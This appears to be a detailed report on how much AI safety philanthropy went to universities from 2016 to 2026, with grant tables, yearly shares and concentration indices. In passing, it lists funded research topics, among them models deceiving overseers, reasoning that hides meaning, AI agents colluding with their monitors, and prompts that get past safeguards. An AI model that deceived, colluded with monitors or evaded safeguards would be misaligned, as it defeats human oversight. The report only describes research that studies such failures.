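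The table follows the funder's labels and leaves the package out. Oxford still appears in 2018 because Coefficient made a separate gift of $429,770 for Allan Dafoe's research on the global politics of advanced AI. Coefficient lists the University of Oxford as the recipient, so the gift isn't among the eight grants listed under FHI. Coefficient had also funded Dafoe's work in 2017, when he was at Yale.

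Counting the whole $12.25 million package would raise the 2018 figure from $0.4 million to $12.7 million, but it would also count money for Oxford's work on pandemics as AI safety funding. The true figure is somewhere in between, and universities probably received more in 2018 than the table shows.

### Georgetown's $102 million

Coefficient's grant to launch CSET in January 2019 was ten times the size of its first grant to CHAI and went to policy analysts rather than computer scientists. CSET's director, Jason Matheny, had led the US intelligence community's research agency, and his founding team included former intelligence officials. They planned to advise the US government on AI and national security, publish reports on developments abroad, and train people for policy jobs.

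In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy argued for the grant on the grounds that governments would face important decisions about AI and needed good advice. It worried that national security officials focused too much on staying ahead technologically and too little on accidents or arms races. It also saw a risk that CSET would draw attention to AI too early and prompt harmful regulation. It attributed the grant's size partly to the long commitment a new centre needs.

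Two more general support grants followed in 2021. Open Philanthropy records $8 million in January, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records $38.92 million over three years. With the launch grant, they total $101.92 million. This agrees with CSET's announcement that its main funder had increased its grant by $42 million, bringing total funds to more than $100 million from 2019 to 2025. The increase is $4.9 million less than the two 2021 grants combined, perhaps because the announcement covered only part of them.

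A search of the grant records for Georgetown could easily miss this money. The database lists the recipient of all three grants as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and names the university in the descriptions. A search of the recipient field for "Georgetown University" would find a $239,061 policy fellowship from December 2022 instead.

CSET's grants make up about 64 percent of the broad count from 2016 to 2022. They account for almost all of the 2019 peak and three quarters of the 2021 peak.

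### Professors and doctoral students

Besides the large awards, Coefficient funded individual machine learning researchers and their students. The identified project grants and doctoral fellowships total at least $15.4 million for 2017 to 2022, excluding the large open call in 2022.

A typical project grant paid for students in one professor's lab. In December 2019, for example, Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley received $1.11 million over three years. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* lists topics including robustness (whether AI systems work reliably in unfamiliar conditions) and value learning (how systems infer what people want). In 2021, Percy Liang at Stanford received $1.5 million over three years. Coefficient hoped the grant would speed up technical work and bring younger researchers into alignment, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment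 Research (2021)*.

The fellowships account for $8.7 million of the $15.4 million. Open Philanthropy lists five annual classes from 2018 to 2022, each funded with between $1 million and $2.3 million. The 2019 class had eight doctoral researchers, who shared about $2.3 million over five years (Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*). That is about $290,000 each, or $58,000 a year.

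The database lists the fellowship as the recipient, so the table includes these awards in the totals but not in the university counts. Adding them would raise the broad count for the whole period by only about 5 percent, but it would raise the 2020 count from $0.6 million to $2.9 million.

### MIT, the open call and FTX in 2022

In March 2022 MIT received a four-year grant of $13,277,348 for Neil Thompson's research on the trends and impacts of AI and computing. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)* and Open Philanthropy's grant page both give this amount. The grant was about 24 times as large as Thompson's first, which was $550,688 in November 2020. He planned to hire staff and expand his lab.

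This grant belongs only in the broad count. Thompson's group models how AI develops and affects the economy, which may help people prepare for dangerous systems but doesn't make the systems safer. Coefficient classed the 2020 grant as more than 90 percent AI governance. MIT has a smaller amount in the narrow count, from a $1.43 million grant for research on adversarial robustness, or how well AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. Open Philanthropy lists that grant between awards from November 2020 and March 2022, and it appears under 2021 in the table.

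The month after MIT's award, Coefficient funded a large group of alignment projects through an open call. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* invited academics, company researchers and independent applicants to apply for up to $1 million over up to two years. Recipients included David Bau at Northeastern University, for work on interpretability (understanding what happens inside AI models), and Samuel Bowman at New York University, for work on improving human feedback to AI systems. Other awards went to researchers in Canada, Israel and Britain.

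The published amount for this group has risen twice. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* originally listed $14,459,002. Open Philanthropy raised the figure to $15,700,072 in March 2024, and Good Ventures' page of the same title lists $16,604,737 as of May 2025. The list of recipients also gained professors at Stanford, Illinois, Cambridge and the Technion in Israel. If Coefficient chose some of them after 2022, the table counts their money in too early a year.

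Not all of the $16.6 million went to universities. The successive versions name 28 people, of whom 23 worked at universities or similar academic institutions. Of the other five, one was at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, and four had no listed institution. Coefficient did not publish individual amounts. If those five each received the $1 million maximum and all other recipients were at universities, universities would have received $11.6 million, and the broad count for 2022 would fall from $31.4 million to $26.4 million. The table therefore marks the 2022 university figures as approximate rather than as minimums.

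The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the other big donor of 2022. It lasted only from February to November. According to an estimate in the field-wide tally, based on the fund's own grant list, it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August. The tally doesn't separate universities from other recipients, so the table counts none of this money as going to universities. If universities received a quarter of it, or $8 million, their share for 2022 would be 37 percent instead of 30.

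A university on the FTX fund's list may not have kept its award. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and many recipients of donations made after 11 August had to return them.

### A trend or a few large awards?

The broad count did not rise steadily. Seven entries account for 94 percent of it: three grants to CSET, two to CHAI, one to MIT, and the 2022 open call. Including the missing smaller grants would reduce that percentage somewhat, but they couldn't produce the peaks in 2019 and 2021.

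Without those seven entries, the known grants to universities and the doctoral fellowships together totaled between $1.7 million and $3.9 million each year from 2017 to 2022. The total was $3.4 million in 2017 and $3.3 million in 2022. More complete records would raise some of these figures, especially for 2017. The figures show little sign of steady growth in Coefficient's ordinary support for academics.

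Open Philanthropy wrote that its annual spending on AI governance "fluctuates greatly from year to year", depending on how much time staff had and which opportunities they found. A new centre with a director it trusted could receive $55 million one year, and there might be no similar grant the next.

In 2022, one funding round spread a large sum for technical research across many universities for the first time in the series, though a single round doesn't make a trend. Until then, CHAI had received about three quarters of the narrow count, and a handful of other labs had received the rest. The 2022 round, an open call, funded researchers at more than 20 institutions, including several with no earlier grant in these records. Its $16.6 million was also more than all the known technical grants to university labs other than CHAI in the previous six years combined.

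## How much have grants to academics grown since 2023?

Academics received more AI safety grants and more money in 2025 than in 2024, but it is unclear whether their share of the total rose or fell. Known grants to universities rose from about $12 million in 2024 to about $36 million in 2025. Total giving grew about threefold over the same period by one estimate and sixfold by another. In 2026, the largest awards that donors disclosed went to organisations outside universities.

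The table continues the series from 2016 to 2022 and uses the same counts. A plus sign again means the figure is a minimum.

| Year | All AI safety philanthropy | Universities, narrow count | Universities, broad count | Broad share | Awards behind the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $85M | $0+ | $0.3M+ | unknown | Student fellowship at Chicago, $0.3M |
| 2024 | $91M–$196M | $11.8M+ | $11.8M+ | roughly 6–26% | Nine grants for AI benchmarks, $11.0M |
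| 2025 | about $566M | $22.9M+ | $35.8M+ | roughly 6–19% | Schmidt Sciences, $10M; Berkeley, $7.4M; Oxford, $5.4M |
| 2026 | $1B+ | $0.1M+ | $0.1M+ | unknown | Schmidt Sciences award at Ohio State, $0.1M |

The totals come from different sources. The $85 million for 2023 is the sum of Coefficient Giving's $46 million in the field-wide tally of January 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $33 million on its own chart, and the Long-Term Future Fund's usual $5 million to $6 million. That sum is slightly too high because the chart includes other causes. The lower total for 2024 is the tally's figure excluding government and company money. The higher total replaces the grants Coefficient had listed by then with the $168 million it later said it had committed. The 2025 total is the sum of Manifund's estimates for each funder, which overlap slightly.

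The university figures for 2025 include Coefficient's awards up to June, the grants to Ohio State University and all of Schmidt Sciences' $10 million. University awards from later in the year would raise these figures.

The 2023 row is the weakest. Its only entry is a $285,000 grant for a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago, which Good Ventures files under "Effective Altruism" rather than AI. Coefficient also supported academics indirectly through the NSF's programme on safe machine learning. If all of Coefficient's $5 million went into the awards the NSF announced in 2023, it paid for a little under half of them. That would bring the extended count for 2023 to about $5.3 million, nearly twenty times the broad count.

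### An open call for benchmarks

Coefficient usually finds its own grantees, which favours researchers its staff know or have heard about. An open call lets other professors apply. Coefficient opened two calls on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, one for benchmarks that test the models and one for studying and forecasting their effects. Academics, non-profits and independent researchers could apply, and Coefficient was also willing to fund specific projects inside companies (Open Philanthropy).

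The benchmark call covered "agents", language models that carry out tasks on a computer with little human help. Open Philanthropy says the call closed in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants. Universities received at least nine grants on the call's subject.

| University | Amount | What the benchmark measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | $2,937,000 | Cyberattacks | Good Ventures |
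| New York University | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations | Good Ventures |
| Maryland | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| Princeton | $1,045,620 | Software engineering | Longterm Wiki |
| Stanford | $880,000 | Ideas for machine learning research | Longterm Wiki |
| Princeton | $863,143 | AI research and development | Longterm Wiki |
| Boston University | $756,396 | Academic machine learning research | Good Ventures |
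| Carnegie Mellon | $547,452 | Web-based office and software work | Open Philanthropy |
| ETH Zurich | $130,000 | Attacks on published AI defences | Open Philanthropy |

These nine grants total $10.96 million, or 44 percent of the call. The funder explicitly tied five of them, worth $7.5 million together, to the call. The other four probably belong to it too, because they closely match its subject and period.

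Two awards went to recipients outside universities: $1.7 million to the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that works to make research more reliable, and $400,000 to Straumli for a benchmark on cyberattacks (Open Philanthropy). That leaves about $11.9 million without an identified recipient, so universities could have received from 44 to 92 percent of the money. The upper end of the 2024 range in the yearly table is the total if universities received all of the unidentified money.

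The Center for Open Science grant also supported academics. According to Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark*, the grant's purpose was to test whether language models can evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research. *Benchmark* (Wu 2024) names Pennsylvania State University, Notre Dame and Old Dominion University as partners. Their share belongs in the extended count, but nobody has published how the partners divided the $1.7 million.

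The table counts these benchmark grants as safety research because the funder made them to reduce risks from AI and classes them as technical safety work. A reader could reasonably object that while a benchmark for cyberattacks can warn people that AI systems are becoming dangerous, one for software engineering can also show developers what to improve next. Without these grants, the narrow count for 2024 would fall from $11.8 million to $0.9 million. That remainder comes from a two-year gift to the University of Texas at Austin for work led by Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox, which was partly for building up the field (Longterm Wiki).

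### The $40 million call for technical research

In early 2025 Coefficient opened a broader call for proposals, expecting to spend roughly $40 million over five months. The call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), divided its 21 research areas into five groups. The largest group covered ways of seeing what happens inside a model, and others covered deliberate attempts to make models misbehave and signs that a model might be deceiving its overseers. Coefficient favoured eight areas and set a high bar for three others, including entirely new plans for controlling AI systems far more capable than people.

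Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and could submit more than one. Coefficient expected to reply within two weeks, and then invited promising applicants to send a full proposal with a research plan, a timeline and a budget. Small grants would usually require only the proposal and a short video call. Larger grants needed more discussion, but Coefficient aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. It also had to complete legal checks before paying.

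Applicants didn't need a record in AI safety. Coefficient encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, because it had seen many researchers move into the field and do useful work. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants could request money to run experiments on commercial AI models, pay salaries on a project lasting six months to two years, or start a new academic lab. People still looking for a faculty job could also apply for the start-up money.

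That last option probably mattered most for attracting new academics. Young researchers choosing a field for their first lab need money before they have results to show, and Coefficient offered it before they had accepted a job. But the call was also open to independent organisations, so professors had to compete with full-time safety researchers.

The main deadline was 15 April 2025. Coefficient kept the form open until 15 July for applicants it had asked to revise their proposals, and considered other late submissions only if they met a high bar.

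The two awards clearly linked to this call both went to Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State. The university announced them in September 2025, according to a copy of the announcement on Granted AI, a search site for grants. By March 2026 Ohio State's researchers had received over $800,000 from Coefficient for work on unintended behaviour by AI agents, failures of generalisation, and models that collude with the systems meant to monitor them (TDAI). The yearly table lists $800,000 under 2025, though part of it may belong to 2026.

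Other grants from the same months closely match the call's subjects. Good Ventures lists $584,108 for Carnegie Mellon to study "robust unlearning", or removing dangerous knowledge from a model so that nobody can easily recover it. Michigan State received $484,000 under the same title that month (Good Ventures), so the two universities were probably working together. Maryland received $218,000 to study encoded reasoning, where a model's written reasoning carries a hidden meaning. Meridian, an independent organisation, received $244,614 in the same month to work on the same problem (Good Ventures, *Grants Database*).

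Together with Ohio State's money, these grants come to about $2.1 million, or 5 percent of the planned $40 million. This is a poor guide to the final total because Coefficient was still considering applications in July, and most of the known grants date from June or earlier.

In February 2025 Coefficient also opened a follow-up to the benchmark call. It sought proposals for benchmarks relevant to catastrophic risks, better methods for testing models, and ways to give outside testers access to models. Berkeley's $3.39 million grant for a cyberattack benchmark and Stanford's $1.92 million grant for "robust AI benchmarks", both from June 2025, fit that description.

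### The main university grants of 2025

Coefficient kept making large grants to particular professors and centres alongside open calls. Its eight biggest known grants to universities in 2025 account for $22.1 million of the $25.8 million it is known to have given them that year.

| University | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | $5,423,018 | Technical AI governance programme, four years | Good Ventures |
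| MIT | $3,600,000 | Research on AI trends and impacts | Open Philanthropy |
| Berkeley | $3,390,000 | Cyberattack benchmark | Good Ventures |
| Hebrew University | $2,725,000 | Governance of AI Lab | Good Ventures |
| Berkeley | $2,587,634 | Computing for Jacob Steinhardt's lab, three years | Good Ventures |
| Stanford | $1,922,145 | Robust AI benchmarks | Good Ventures |
| Texas at Austin | $1,650,000 | AI safety and complexity theory, three years | Longterm Wiki |
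| Berkeley | $775,000 | Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab | Open Philanthropy |

Oxford's grant was for a new programme in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The programme supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics who do technical analysis useful for governing AI. The grant comes to about $1.4 million a year, slightly more than CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, received annually from its first big grant. But it belongs only in the broad count, like the awards to MIT and Hebrew University. Together, the three make up 46 percent of the money Coefficient is known to have given universities that year.

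MIT's award was much smaller than the $13.3 million that Neil Thompson's group received in 2022 for research under the same title. The earlier grant ran for four years, so the two probably overlapped, and a smaller top-up doesn't necessarily mean the funder had lost interest.

Scott Aaronson, who leads the project at Texas, studies computational complexity, the theory of which problems computers can solve efficiently. The grant pays for research connecting that theory to AI safety, which would have been hard to fit into a programme aimed only at machine learning labs.

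The smaller grants cover many kinds of university work that now count as AI safety. Berkeley received $499,597 to study how the most advanced models behave and $100,000 for a summer course on testing AI systems by attacking them. Stanford received $165,000 for a summer programme on transformative AI (Open Philanthropy). The University of Illinois received $615,000 over two years for Daniel Kang to develop a way for outsiders to check facts about a model without seeing its internal parameters. Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* traces the money to another open call, on AI governance. The table's narrow count therefore excludes the Illinois grant, although the research is technical.

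Counting grants by recipient also misses some of Kang's funding. In December 2024, Coefficient made a separate two-year grant of $680,000 for his research on AI benchmarks. It names Kang himself as the recipient, so the grant is missing from the university figures even though he is a professor doing academic research. Including it would raise the 2024 count by 6 percent.

The University of Chicago's fellowship is a smaller example of the same problem. Coefficient gave the 2025 programme $380,800 through an open call for training and fieldbuilding, but only $244,728 went to the university. The rest went to BERI, the charity that buys things for university groups (Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*).

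Coefficient also gave $2 million over two years to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal that works closely with the city's universities but is a separate non-profit. It also gave $264,666 to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government for a project on protecting advanced AI systems from theft. The table omits the Oxford grant because it could belong to either 2024 or 2025, but including it would hardly change the share in either year.

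### Schmidt Sciences and the shared funds

Schmidt Sciences contributed more to the growth in the number of academic grants than Coefficient did. In 2025 Schmidt funded 27 projects, mostly at universities, while Coefficient made at least 19 university grants. Coefficient's known university grants were larger, averaging about $1.4 million compared with $370,000 for Schmidt.

Schmidt has not published a total for the 21 projects that followed. Sachin Kumar at Ohio State received $92,364 for work on the safety of language models "at inference time" (while they answer questions), which is also the subject of the 21 projects. If that amount was typical, the 21 projects cost about $2 million in total, compared with the nearly $8 million that the 2025 average would suggest. This estimate rests on a single award, and the others could be much larger.

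The foundation's 2026 calls invited academics to apply for bigger grants. *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research* (Griffin, 2026) describes two levels of funding, with up to $1 million for focused projects and $1 million to more than $5 million for larger teams working over several years. Applicants could also ask for computing power. A separate call on interpretability offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods of detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour in language models.

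The third call, on the safety of many interacting AI agents, offered up to $10 million in joint funding. The funders included Google DeepMind and the UK research agency ARIA, so only part of that money is philanthropic. Schmidt originally planned to decide on the first two calls in summer 2026. One grant at the top of the largest range would equal half of what Schmidt gave to AI safety in 2025, so the results could change the 2026 figures considerably.

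Coefficient gave FAR.AI $12 million to make smaller grants, and some of that money went to academics. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* lists four academic recipients: Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, Wenbo Guo at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Ashwinee Panda at Maryland and Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich. Their projects ranged from explaining the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs to making safety training harder to undo. The extended count excludes these grants because FAR.AI did not publish the amounts, but including them could add up to $12 million.

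Instead of holding an open call, this fund considered only researchers whom trusted experts had nominated, because FAR.AI lacked the staff to evaluate many applications. That saved applicants time but did little to help professors outside the experts' networks. Tramèr also received a direct grant from Coefficient for the ETH Zurich benchmark, so at least one of the four recipients was already known to the original funder.

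The AI Safety Fund raised over $10 million from companies and philanthropists. Its supporters were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients in the fund's second round, chosen from over 100 proposals. They shared more than $5 million. Four were universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. If each received the average award of about $460,000, the four would have received about $1.8 million in total.

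The yearly table leaves out this $1.8 million because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, doesn't say how much came from philanthropists. The amount is too small to affect the overall result. The fund is now closing and plans to spend its remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants are easier to classify as company money. In December 2023, OpenAI launched the $10 million programme to fund research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It offered grants to university labs, non-profits and individual researchers, and fellowships to graduate students. Eric Schmidt helped pay for it, so a small part might count as philanthropy under a looser rule, but counting the grants here would credit donors with a company's spending.

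### Number, dollars and share

Coefficient made at least 10 grants to universities in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Schmidt's 27 projects bring the 2025 total to about 46. That is probably more than in any earlier year, including 2022, when one large call funded 23 academics. The number of recipient universities also grew, from 8 in the known 2024 grants to 13 in Coefficient's 2025 grants alone.

But Coefficient was making more grants overall. It reported more than 240 AI grants in total by May 2024 (Open Philanthropy) and more than 320 a year later (Open Philanthropy). By November 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* put the number above 570. Academics could therefore have received many more grants without becoming a larger part of the programme. Funding one project through separate grants to two universities, as seems to have happened with Carnegie Mellon and Michigan State,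 also raises the count.

Grants to universities also grew in dollar terms. Universities received $35.8 million in 2025, compared with $31.4 million in 2022, the previous high outside the years when Coefficient funded CSET, Georgetown's policy centre. The 2025 total is still well below the $56 million of 2019 and the $62 million of 2021, when CSET received most of the money.

The share going to universities is harder to measure. Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, while its known university grants for technical research rose only from $11.8 million to $12.9 million. The universities' share therefore seems to have fallen from 7 percent to under 4 percent, but the 2025 commitments cover the full year and the known university grants mostly stop in June. Universities would have needed about $12 million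 more by December to keep their 2024 share. Winning roughly 35 percent of the $40 million technical call would have provided that, and they received at least 44 percent of the benchmark call.

It is fairer to compare universities with other recipients in the same lists. Good Ventures' and Open Philanthropy's lists for December 2024 to June 2025 include 56 AI-related grants worth $108.3 million, including those for training and fieldbuilding. Universities received 18 of these grants (32 percent), worth $25.9 million (24 percent of the money).

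The lists were still incomplete at that point. One award, $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, was almost as much as all 18 university grants combined. Without it, universities would have received 31 percent of the money.

If universities received 24 percent of the money on Coefficient's 2025 lists, they got about $98 million from Coefficient. With Schmidt's $10 million, that would be 19 percent of all AI safety philanthropy that year, the upper end of the range in the table. The lower end, 6 percent, assumes that universities received only the grants already identified. The actual share is probably between the two, and the range for 2024 is even wider, so the records can't show whether the universities' share rose or fell between 2024 and 2025.

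Universities' share of AI safety philanthropy has almost certainly fallen since 2016–2022, mainly because there has been no new grant on the scale of CSET's. Universities received about 45 percent of the money in that period, or 23 percent if Georgetown's grants are removed from both the university money and the total. For 2024 and 2025 combined, the known grants come to about 7 percent of the lower estimate of total giving, and the share is only 20 percent even under the generous assumptions. It is less certain that the share has fallen for universities other than Georgetown, since 20 percent is close to 23.

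### The largest awards of 2026

The three largest awards Coefficient publicly named in 2026 totaled about $298 million. Resolution received $160 million, and Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, received more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, received $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years (Coefficient Giving).

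Resolution's grant alone was slightly larger than the $159 million that all universities are known to have received from 2016 to 2022. Counting each grant in full in the year it was awarded makes the three grants look somewhat larger than the yearly spending they will support, but the same is true of the big university grants in the earlier years.

These awards would lower the universities' share even if nothing else changed. Suppose Coefficient gives $1 billion in 2026, and universities receive 24 percent of what remains after the three awards. They would get about $168 million, far more than in any previous year, but their share would fall from 24 to 17 percent. If they received only $25.8 million, the known total from Coefficient in 2025, their share would be under 3 percent.

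Professors with ordinary research projects also had fewer open calls to apply to in autumn 2026 than in spring 2025. Coefficient's call on AI governance closed in January 2026, and the funder reassigned staff from the call to look for important gaps themselves, according to a copy of its notice on Granted AI. Coefficient said it might open more governance calls later and still expected to increase its giving in that area. On 1 November 2026, its open calls covered training, events and similar fieldbuilding, while Project Tailwind was for founders of new organisations. Schmidt had no open call for AI safety research.

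The universities' share will therefore probably fall in 2026, but this is not established. Coefficient's two public lists showed 88 grants by 1 November, but they omit several of the biggest awards and perhaps many university grants. To match even the low estimate of 6 percent for 2025, universities would need about $63 million of Coefficient's expected $1 billion. Several large grants to centres, or a few dozen project grants of the size Coefficient gave in 2025, could provide that amount.

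## Which universities receive the most, and how concentrated is the money?

Georgetown has received more AI safety philanthropy than all other named universities in the grant records combined. Three grants to its policy centre, CSET, total $101.9 million, or 54 percent of the $187.8 million that donors are known to have given to named universities from 2016 to 2026. Berkeley and MIT follow with more than $20 million each, then Stanford and Oxford with roughly $9 million each. No other university has a known total above $3 million.

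| Rank | University | Broad count | Narrow count | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Georgetown | $101.9M | $0 | Policy research at CSET |
| 2 | Berkeley | $29.2M | $29.0M | Stuart Russell's centre, CHAI |
| 3 | MIT | $21.8M | $1.4M | Research on AI trends |
| 4 | Stanford | $9.0M | $8.7M | Benchmarks |
| 5 | Oxford | $8.5M | $0.4M | AI governance |
| 6 | Hebrew University | $2.7M | $0 | Governance of AI Lab |
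| 7 | Texas at Austin | $2.5M | $2.5M | Complexity theory and AI safety |
| 8 | New York University | $2.1M | $2.1M | Cyber operations benchmark |
| 9 | Maryland | $1.9M | $1.9M | Cybersecurity benchmark |
| 10 | Princeton | $1.9M | $1.9M | Benchmarks |
| 11 | Ohio State | $1.4M | $1.4M | Safety of AI agents |
| 12 | Carnegie Mellon | $1.1M | $1.1M | Unlearning and benchmarks |
| | 11 others | $3.7M | $2.3M | |
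| | Total | $187.8M | $52.9M | |

The table combines the awards in the yearly tables with smaller ones from funders' lists and universities' announcements. The 11 others received between $27,000 (Rutgers) and $756,000 (Boston University). Among them, Cornell received $342,645 for Lionel Levine's alignment research, and the University of Minnesota received $74,132 for benchmarks (Open Philanthropy). Other funders add little. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor, about $65,000, to develop ways of measuring AI systems' capacity for coercion.

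The ranking leaves out $26.1 million that went mostly to academics, because the funders have not published the individual amounts. That money came from the $16.6 million open call of 2022 and $9.5 million of Schmidt Sciences' 2025 projects. The ranking therefore understates some universities' totals, probably by less than $1 million each in most cases.

On the narrow count, which covers only technical research, Berkeley has 55 percent of the named money and Stanford 17 percent. Texas, New York University (NYU), Maryland and Princeton come next. MIT drops from third place to seventh and Oxford from fifth to thirteenth, because donors mostly funded economics and governance there.

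### What the money paid for at the best-known universities

People often name Berkeley, Stanford, MIT, NYU, Oxford and Cambridge as the universities that dominate AI safety funding. Of these, Berkeley has the widest range of technical work. CHAI received $17.7 million of Berkeley's $29.2 million, but Berkeley would still rank third without it. Jacob Steinhardt's lab received $3.7 million for students and computing power. Grants for two benchmarks, one for cyberattacks and one for software engineering, totaled $4.1 million.

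Open Philanthropy also lists several smaller Berkeley grants that are not in the yearly tables. Dawn Song and David Wagner each received $330,000 for research on adversarial robustness, and Aditi Raghunathan received $87,829 for the same. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity received two grants totalling $45,000 for work on AI standards. Open Philanthropy labels only 11 of the 25 Berkeley grants on its list as AI grants. The other 14, worth $11.5 million, are mostly for subjects such as ageing, tuberculosis and alternatives to meat, and including them would inflate Berkeley's total by about 40 percent.

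At MIT, 93 percent of the money went to one researcher, Neil Thompson. His first grant, in 2020, paid for projects on how better algorithms affect economic growth, how much computing power machine learning methods use, and what deep learning projects cost (Open Philanthropy). He later received three larger grants. One of them, $2,911,324 over four years from July 2023 (Open Philanthropy), is missing from the yearly table. Including it raises the known university money for 2023 from $0.3 million to $3.2 million. MIT's only other known direct grant is the $1.43 million for adversarial robustness.

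Stanford's money is spread over more groups, and nearly two thirds of it is for benchmarks. The computer scientist Percy Liang received $1,337,600 in May 2017 (Open Philanthropy, *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*) and $1.5 million in 2021. The 2017 grant raises the known university total for that year from $3.4 million to $4.8 million. Professor Clark Barrett and the student Scott Viteri received $153,820 for alignment research (Open Philanthropy). Another $120,000 paid for a workshop that Erik Brynjolfsson's Digital Economy Lab helped organise on the economic effects of transformative AI (Open Philanthropy).

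The table omits two grants to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative: $1.5 million for education about global catastrophic risks and $630,000 in general support (Open Philanthropy). This was a closer call, but Coefficient Giving filed neither grant under AI, and the initiative's subject is broader. Including them would raise Stanford's total to $11.1 million and leave it in fourth place.

The same question affects Oxford's total far more. The table includes only one grant to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the $2 million that Coefficient filed under AI. Adding the rest of Coefficient's money for FHI, except the biosecurity grant, would raise Oxford's total from $8.5 million to $26.8 million, ahead of MIT's. Oxford's true total is somewhere between those two figures.

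Most of Oxford's other money is the $5.4 million for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (Open Philanthropy). Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin at the Blavatnik School of Government lead the smaller project on protecting AI systems from theft (Open Philanthropy). The only known technical grant is $371,000 to Lin Li and Yarin Gal for work on prompts that get past a language model's safeguards (University of Oxford, *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety*). One possible defence is adversarial training in the model's "latent space", which exposes the model to attacks on its internal representations as well as on the text it reads.

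NYU's $2.1 million comes from a single benchmark grant. Samuel Bowman's lab also received money from the 2022 open call. If it received the call's average of about $590,000 per person, NYU's total would be $2.7 million and it would move up to seventh place.

Cambridge has no direct grant of known size, but one of its professors received funding through the 2022 call. The call limited each project to $1 million, so Cambridge's total is probably small.

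### Four universities rather than six

The six universities together received $70.5 million, or 38 percent of the named money. Georgetown alone received more than that. The six received 82 percent of the named money that didn't go to Georgetown, which fits the common claim much better.

But Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Oxford account for 80 of those 82 percentage points. NYU accounts for the other 2, and Cambridge adds nothing. On the broad count, Hebrew University and Texas have each received more from known grants than NYU. It would be fairer to say that these four universities dominate the money outside Georgetown, and that Berkeley and Stanford dominate technical research.

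### Calculating the concentration

The concentration ratio is the share of the money that goes to the largest few recipients. The six largest on the broad count are Georgetown, Berkeley, MIT, Stanford, Oxford and Hebrew University:

> $173.1M ÷ $187.8M = 92 percent

Without Georgetown, Texas becomes the sixth university and the total falls to $85.9 million:

> $73.7M ÷ $85.9M = 86 percent

This ratio would be the same whether one university had nearly all the money or the six had equal amounts. The Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the universities' squared shares, would be higher in the first case because squaring gives large recipients extra weight.

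| University | Share | Share squared | Share without Georgetown | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown | 54.3% | 0.2945 | | |
| Berkeley | 15.5% | 0.0241 | 34.0% | 0.1154 |
| MIT | 11.6% | 0.0134 | 25.3% | 0.0642 |
| Stanford | 4.8% | 0.0023 | 10.5% | 0.0110 |
| Oxford | 4.5% | 0.0020 | 9.9% | 0.0098 |
| 18 others | 9.3% | 0.0009 | 20.3% | 0.0042 |
| Index | | 0.34 | | 0.20 |

An index of 0.34 is about what three equal recipients would produce, and 0.20 is what five would produce. Georgetown's share contributes 0.29 of the 0.34. The 18 universities that received the least hardly affect the index, even though they received a fifth of the money that went to universities other than Georgetown.

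These figures omit the $26.1 million with no published breakdown, which funders divided among roughly 50 projects. If each project went to a different university outside the table, the six largest recipients would have 81 percent of the money, with an index of 0.26. Without Georgetown, the six largest would have 66 percent, with an index of 0.12. This assumption understates the concentration, because Stanford and NYU certainly received some of the $26.1 million. Without Georgetown, the six largest therefore probably have between 66 and 86 percent of the money, with an index between 0.12 and 0.20.

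For technical research alone, the six largest recipients have 87 percent of the money that went to named universities, and the index is again 0.34. Berkeley's share of this narrower count is about the same as Georgetown's share of the broad one. The $26.1 million makes a bigger difference to the narrower count because it equals half of the technical money that went to named universities. Adding it on the same assumption lowers the top six's share to 59 percent and the index to 0.15.

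### Why a list of large grants misleads

In an old list of Coefficient's 50 largest AI grants, Georgetown received about $102 million, Berkeley $24 million, MIT $20 million, Oxford $5 million and Stanford $3 million. Neither NYU nor Cambridge is on the list. The list alone would suggest that a handful of universities received practically everything.

Counting only the grants of $2.5 million or more in the fuller records gives almost the same amounts. These thirteen grants total $156.3 million and went to six universities, so the concentration ratio is automatically 100 percent. The index rises from 0.34 to 0.47, or from 0.20 to 0.33 without Georgetown.

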